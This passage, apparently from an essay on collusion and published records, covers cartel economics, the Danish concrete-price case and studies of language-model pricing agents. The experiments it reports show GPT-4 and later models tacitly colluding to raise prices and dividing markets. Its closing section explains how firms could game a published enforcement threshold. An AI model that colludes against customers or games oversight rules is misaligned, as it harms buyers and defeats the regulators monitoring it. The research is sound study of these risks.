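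Delaying publication gives outcomes time to emerge, but it may not keep people candid. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts after five years, when readers can see how the economy responded, yet newcomers still seem to have become more guarded. Prat's model allows for this, because the manager in it can prefer the fashionable bet even when the investor will certainly see the result. Delay also weakens deterrence, since someone who steals today may have left or spent the money before anyone reads the record. A principal worried about theft could give an auditor immediate access while still delaying publication.

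Hansen and colleagues report that the Bank of England's interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting, and that members read out prepared statements explaining their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members still have to defend their views in public eventually, and they can try out half-formed ideas on the first day without seeing them in print. But readers of the second day's transcript cannot tell who changed their mind on the first day, or why.

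## Agents that use the public record to collude

Agents can use a public record to hold one another to a secret agreement. Suppose a landlord asks two plumbers to quote for each repair, and posts the prices he pays so that his tenants can spot inflated bills. If the plumbers have secretly agreed to charge a high price, each can use the posted prices to check whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

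### Why secret agreements fail

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a price agreement tends to break down if its members can give secret discounts. If two plumbers agree on a price, each would like to quietly undercut it and take all the work while the other keeps charging the agreed price. The agreement lasts only if each expects the other to find out and retaliate.

Suppose the two plumbers share a profit of 100 a month at the agreed price. A plumber who charges slightly less takes almost the whole 100 until the other notices, and then competition leaves neither with a profit. Let δ, the measure of patience in the law merchant's model, be 0.8 per month. Keeping to the agreement brings each plumber 50 a month, which is worth 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 today. Cheating is worth only about 100 if the other plumber notices after one month, but about 100 + 80 + 64 + 51 + 41 = 336 if he takes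 five months.

If k is the number of months before he notices, the agreement holds when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to:

δ^k ≥ 1/2

| Months before the other plumber notices | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold at δ = 0.8? | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 244 | just | 0.79 |
| 4 | 295 | no | 0.84 |
| 5 | 336 | no | 0.87 |

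This is a version of the penalty condition, but the conduct it deters is a discount, which would have helped the landlord.

Suppose two plumbers have agreed on a price. If prices aren't published, a plumber who gets no calls can't tell whether the other has undercut him or no pipes have burst. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984. Colluding sellers can respond to every slump with a temporary price war, which discourages cheating but costs them profit even when nobody has cheated. If they can see each other's prices, they can check that nobody has cheated and keep charging the agreed price through a slump.

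### Concrete prices in Denmark

Denmark's competition authority seems to have accidentally helped sellers in this way. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so a customer usually has fewer than five plants to choose from. In the early 1990s the producers published list prices but negotiated confidential discounts, averaging 25 to 31 per cent. The authority expected buyers to shop around more if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's figures about once a quarter.

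Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, report that the average price of the two published grades of concrete rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent. Around Aarhus, the second-largest city, concrete prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July, after the authority released its first figures on 8 April. Plants there had charged up to 30 per cent more or less than the local average, but by the end of the period the largest discounts had disappeared and all the plants were within about 4 per cent of the average.

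Albaek and his co-authors considered other causes:

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Demand recovered after a recession | Production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level |
| Producers ran out of capacity | In 1987 they had made over 50 per cent more concrete with about 41 per cent of their plant capacity and 62 per cent of their delivery capacity |
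| Costs rose | Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper |

None of these explains why two plants in Aarhus, 2 kilometres apart and separately owned, raised their prices together by about a quarter. The regional pattern also suggests that publishing the figures raised prices. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

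The main weakness is that Albaek and colleagues lacked a proper comparison. They had no figures from regions without publication, and the authority refused to share the prices it held from before January 1994. Publication is still the best available explanation because it accounts for both the timing and the convergence. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

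The producers' trade association could not easily have supplied the same information. A producer that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie to the association about its prices, so the figures would have needed costly checks. The authority took its figures from invoices, so a cartel could rely on them as much as a buyer could.

### Ledgers kept by sellers

A blockchain can reduce the need to trust sellers while also helping them collude. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2019) models a market in which established sellers face a newcomer whom buyers don't yet trust. A smart contract can release the buyer's payment only if the goods arrive, so the newcomer can compete without a reputation. But the computers that keep the ledger need some information about the trades in order to agree on them. If the sellers run those computers, they also learn how much business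 others are doing.

Suppose, for example, that two sellers set their prices each month before they know whether any buyers will come. Buyers come in three months out of four, and when they do, the sellers share 100 at the agreed price. The sellers are less patient than the plumbers, with δ at 0.6.

| | Each seller sees only his own sales | Both sellers see total sales |
|---|---|---|
| When a seller ends the agreement | After any month in which he sells nothing | After a month in which the other sells and he doesn't |
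| Value of keeping the agreed price | 68 | 94 |
| Value of undercutting it | 75 | 89 |
| Does the agreement hold? | no | yes |

Cong and He conclude that blockchains widen the range of possible outcomes, so customers could end up with more competition or more collusion. They suggest separating the ledger's keepers from its users. That conflicts with the model by Auer and colleagues, in which a ledger with several keepers is reliable only if the keepers also trade on it. A designer may have to accept some risk of collusion in return for more reliable keepers, or pay outside keepers enough to make them reliable.

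### Supervisors who sell their silence

Price agreements hurt customers, but agents can also collude against the principal who employs them. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole studies an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. Output depends on both the worker's effort and his working conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that conditions were good, which he can hide but not forge. If he hides it, the worker can slack and blame the low output on bad conditions, so the worker is willing to pay him to hide it.

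The owner can outbid the worker by rewarding the supervisor for evidence. Suppose a plumber can prove that a landlord's manager billed for a repair that was never done. The manager would lose his deposit of 250 if this came out, so he would pay up to 250 to suppress the proof. If disguising a secret payment uses up a fifth of it, the plumber would receive at most 200, and the landlord needs to offer only slightly more than that. The owner can also reduce what the worker gains from concealment, usually by giving him weaker incentives. Both remedies are costly, and Tirole concludes that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

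A worker might instead pay the supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

Publishing the plumber's reports can make a bribe easier to enforce. The manager can't take the plumber to court for breaking a corrupt promise, but if every accusation appears on a public page, he can pay the plumber for each month without one. If the plumber reported in confidence and the landlord waited before acting, the manager wouldn't know whether the plumber had kept quiet. Services that sign false receipts for an agent, or agents that trade false reviews, could use a public log in the same way to check that each has done its part.

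### Language models that set prices

An AI agent that sets prices for a shop can serve the shop well by colluding with other shops' agents. In the Danish case, managers chose whether to follow their rivals, but language models may follow rivals without anyone asking them to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and kept notes for the next period. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. In 42 runs, the agents typically charged more than the competitive price.

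Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. With one version, which warned against actions that "undermine profitability", total profits came close to those of a single monopolist. Another version, which suggested trying aggressive options and pointed out that a lower price usually brings more sales, led to prices that were lower but still above the competitive level. A regulator would have trouble banning the first version, since it only tells the agent to look after the firm's profits.

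The agents behaved much as Stigler's theory predicts. When one cut its price, the other tended to follow and then gradually return to the higher level. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more than it otherwise would have.

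The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It also reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese resale platform Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but the experiments don't show that those tools collude. Researchers are still studying how robust the effect is and how to prevent it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on the GPT-4 experiments, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites one paper on how fragile collusion between AI agents is and another that argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions.

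The pricing agents could see their rivals' prices in every run. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that visible prices support collusion, but they can't show what the agents would have charged if they had seen less.

### Published rules and fines in a simulated market

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could both make two products, but they tended to divide the market, each concentrating on one. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same kind of market to test whether published rules with penalties could prevent this.

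Each firm could make up to 100 units a round. One product cost it 40 a unit and the other 50, and the costs were the other way round for its rival. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the same model on both sides or two different ones, which gave six combinations. Each combination ran 15 times under each of three conditions:

- Some firms received no rules.
- Some firms' instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them.
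- Some firms faced published rules that a program enforced. It issued warnings, then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Firms that spread their output more evenly could regain good standing.

The enforcement program recorded its decisions in an append-only log, along with a hash of the rules, so an auditor could check which rules had applied. Each round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's. In all three conditions, the firms could also see up to 30 rounds of market history.

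Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm put more than about 84 per cent of its output into one product. Under ordinary competition, a firm would put about 64 per cent into one product because that product is cheaper for it to make.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
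| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six combinations. The written ban had little effect overall, and two firms using GPT-5 Mini divided the market more under it. But in the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, most models always obeyed a rule stated as a command. A model could comply with that rule by choosing a certified supplier once. To comply with the written ban, it had to recognise a gradual pattern across rounds while also trying to maximise profit.

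The threat of a fine was not enough by itself to prevent collusion. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In principle, the fines were large enough to deter the firms. If the firms divided the market perfectly, each would earn 1,800 a round instead of about 1,444, a gain of 356. Even the lowest fine would take 630 of the 1,800, so it would cancel the gain on average if it followed collusion at least 56 per cent of the time.

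Whether the rules helped customers is less clear, because the score measures how the firms divided the products, not what buyers paid. The table gives prices and profits calculated from the experiment's costs and demand. Its last row shows a split that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say was common in the 2024 study.

| | Units each firm makes (cheaper product; other product) | Price | Joint profit per round |
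|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 47; 27 | 63 | 2,889 |
| Perfect collusion | 60; 0 | 70 | 3,600 |
| Common split in the 2024 study | 80; 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 |

The common split would count as severe collusion, yet buyers would pay less than under ordinary competition. The harm here comes from the firms making too little. Dividing products between them isn't harmful in itself, since each makes what it can produce more cheaply.

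The reported profits don't settle the question either. Pairs without rules averaged 79,829 per run, about what they would have earned in 28 rounds of ordinary competition. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds. If they lasted exactly 25, the firms earned about 11 per cent more than competitors would have, but if they lasted 30, the firms earned about 8 per cent less. The paper's measure of excess profit doesn't distinguish these cases, because it appears to compare the profit from a whole run with the profit from a single round of competition.

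The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced rules change how these models behave, but weak evidence that the rules protect buyers. It can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices, which told firms to diversify. It also doesn't show that publishing the rules or keeping the log made any difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines after trial runs in the same market but didn't tune the written ban, which favours the enforced rules, although they collected the final results after choosing the fines. They acknowledge that the study covers only two firms, which couldn't communicate directly, and that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

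### Keeping a record useful to buyers but not to cartels

The Danish authority could have investigated the concrete producers without publishing each plant's prices. If it had kept the invoices to itself, producers would have learned nothing new about their rivals. It could also have published only regional averages. With four sellers of equal size, a 20 per cent discount by one lowers the average by 5 per cent, and the others can't tell who gave it. With two sellers, however, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. Averages offer the least protection in markets with few sellers, where collusion is easiest to organise.

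Delaying publication is not a reliable way to prevent collusion. At a δ of 0.8, the plumbers' agreement fails if cheating takes four months to detect, but at 0.95 it survives a delay of 13 months. Prices that old are of little use to a buyer choosing a supplier this week. The Danish figures were typically about three months old, so they were a poor guide to current offers, but they still let producers see who had been giving discounts. An authority looking for past collusion can use old records without publishing them.

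Online shops can't hide their prices from rivals without also hiding them from customers, so the outcome depends more on who acts on the prices than on who can see them. Among the Maghribi traders, merchants punished agents who had cheated merchants, so the rule protected the people who enforced it. A cartel uses similar methods, but it punishes sellers for offering customers a better price. If only the sellers respond to visible prices, as in the GPT-4 experiments, the visibility helps them keep prices high. Customers need someone on their side who can penalize sellers and whom the sellers can't bribe.

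A program with fixed rules is hard to bribe, but sellers can also read its rules. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, firms had to keep market concentration within a published limit to regain good standing. That limit allowed each firm to keep about 77 per cent of the sales of one product, compared with 64 per cent under ordinary competition. A firm that had studied the rules could have aimed for the 77 per cent share.
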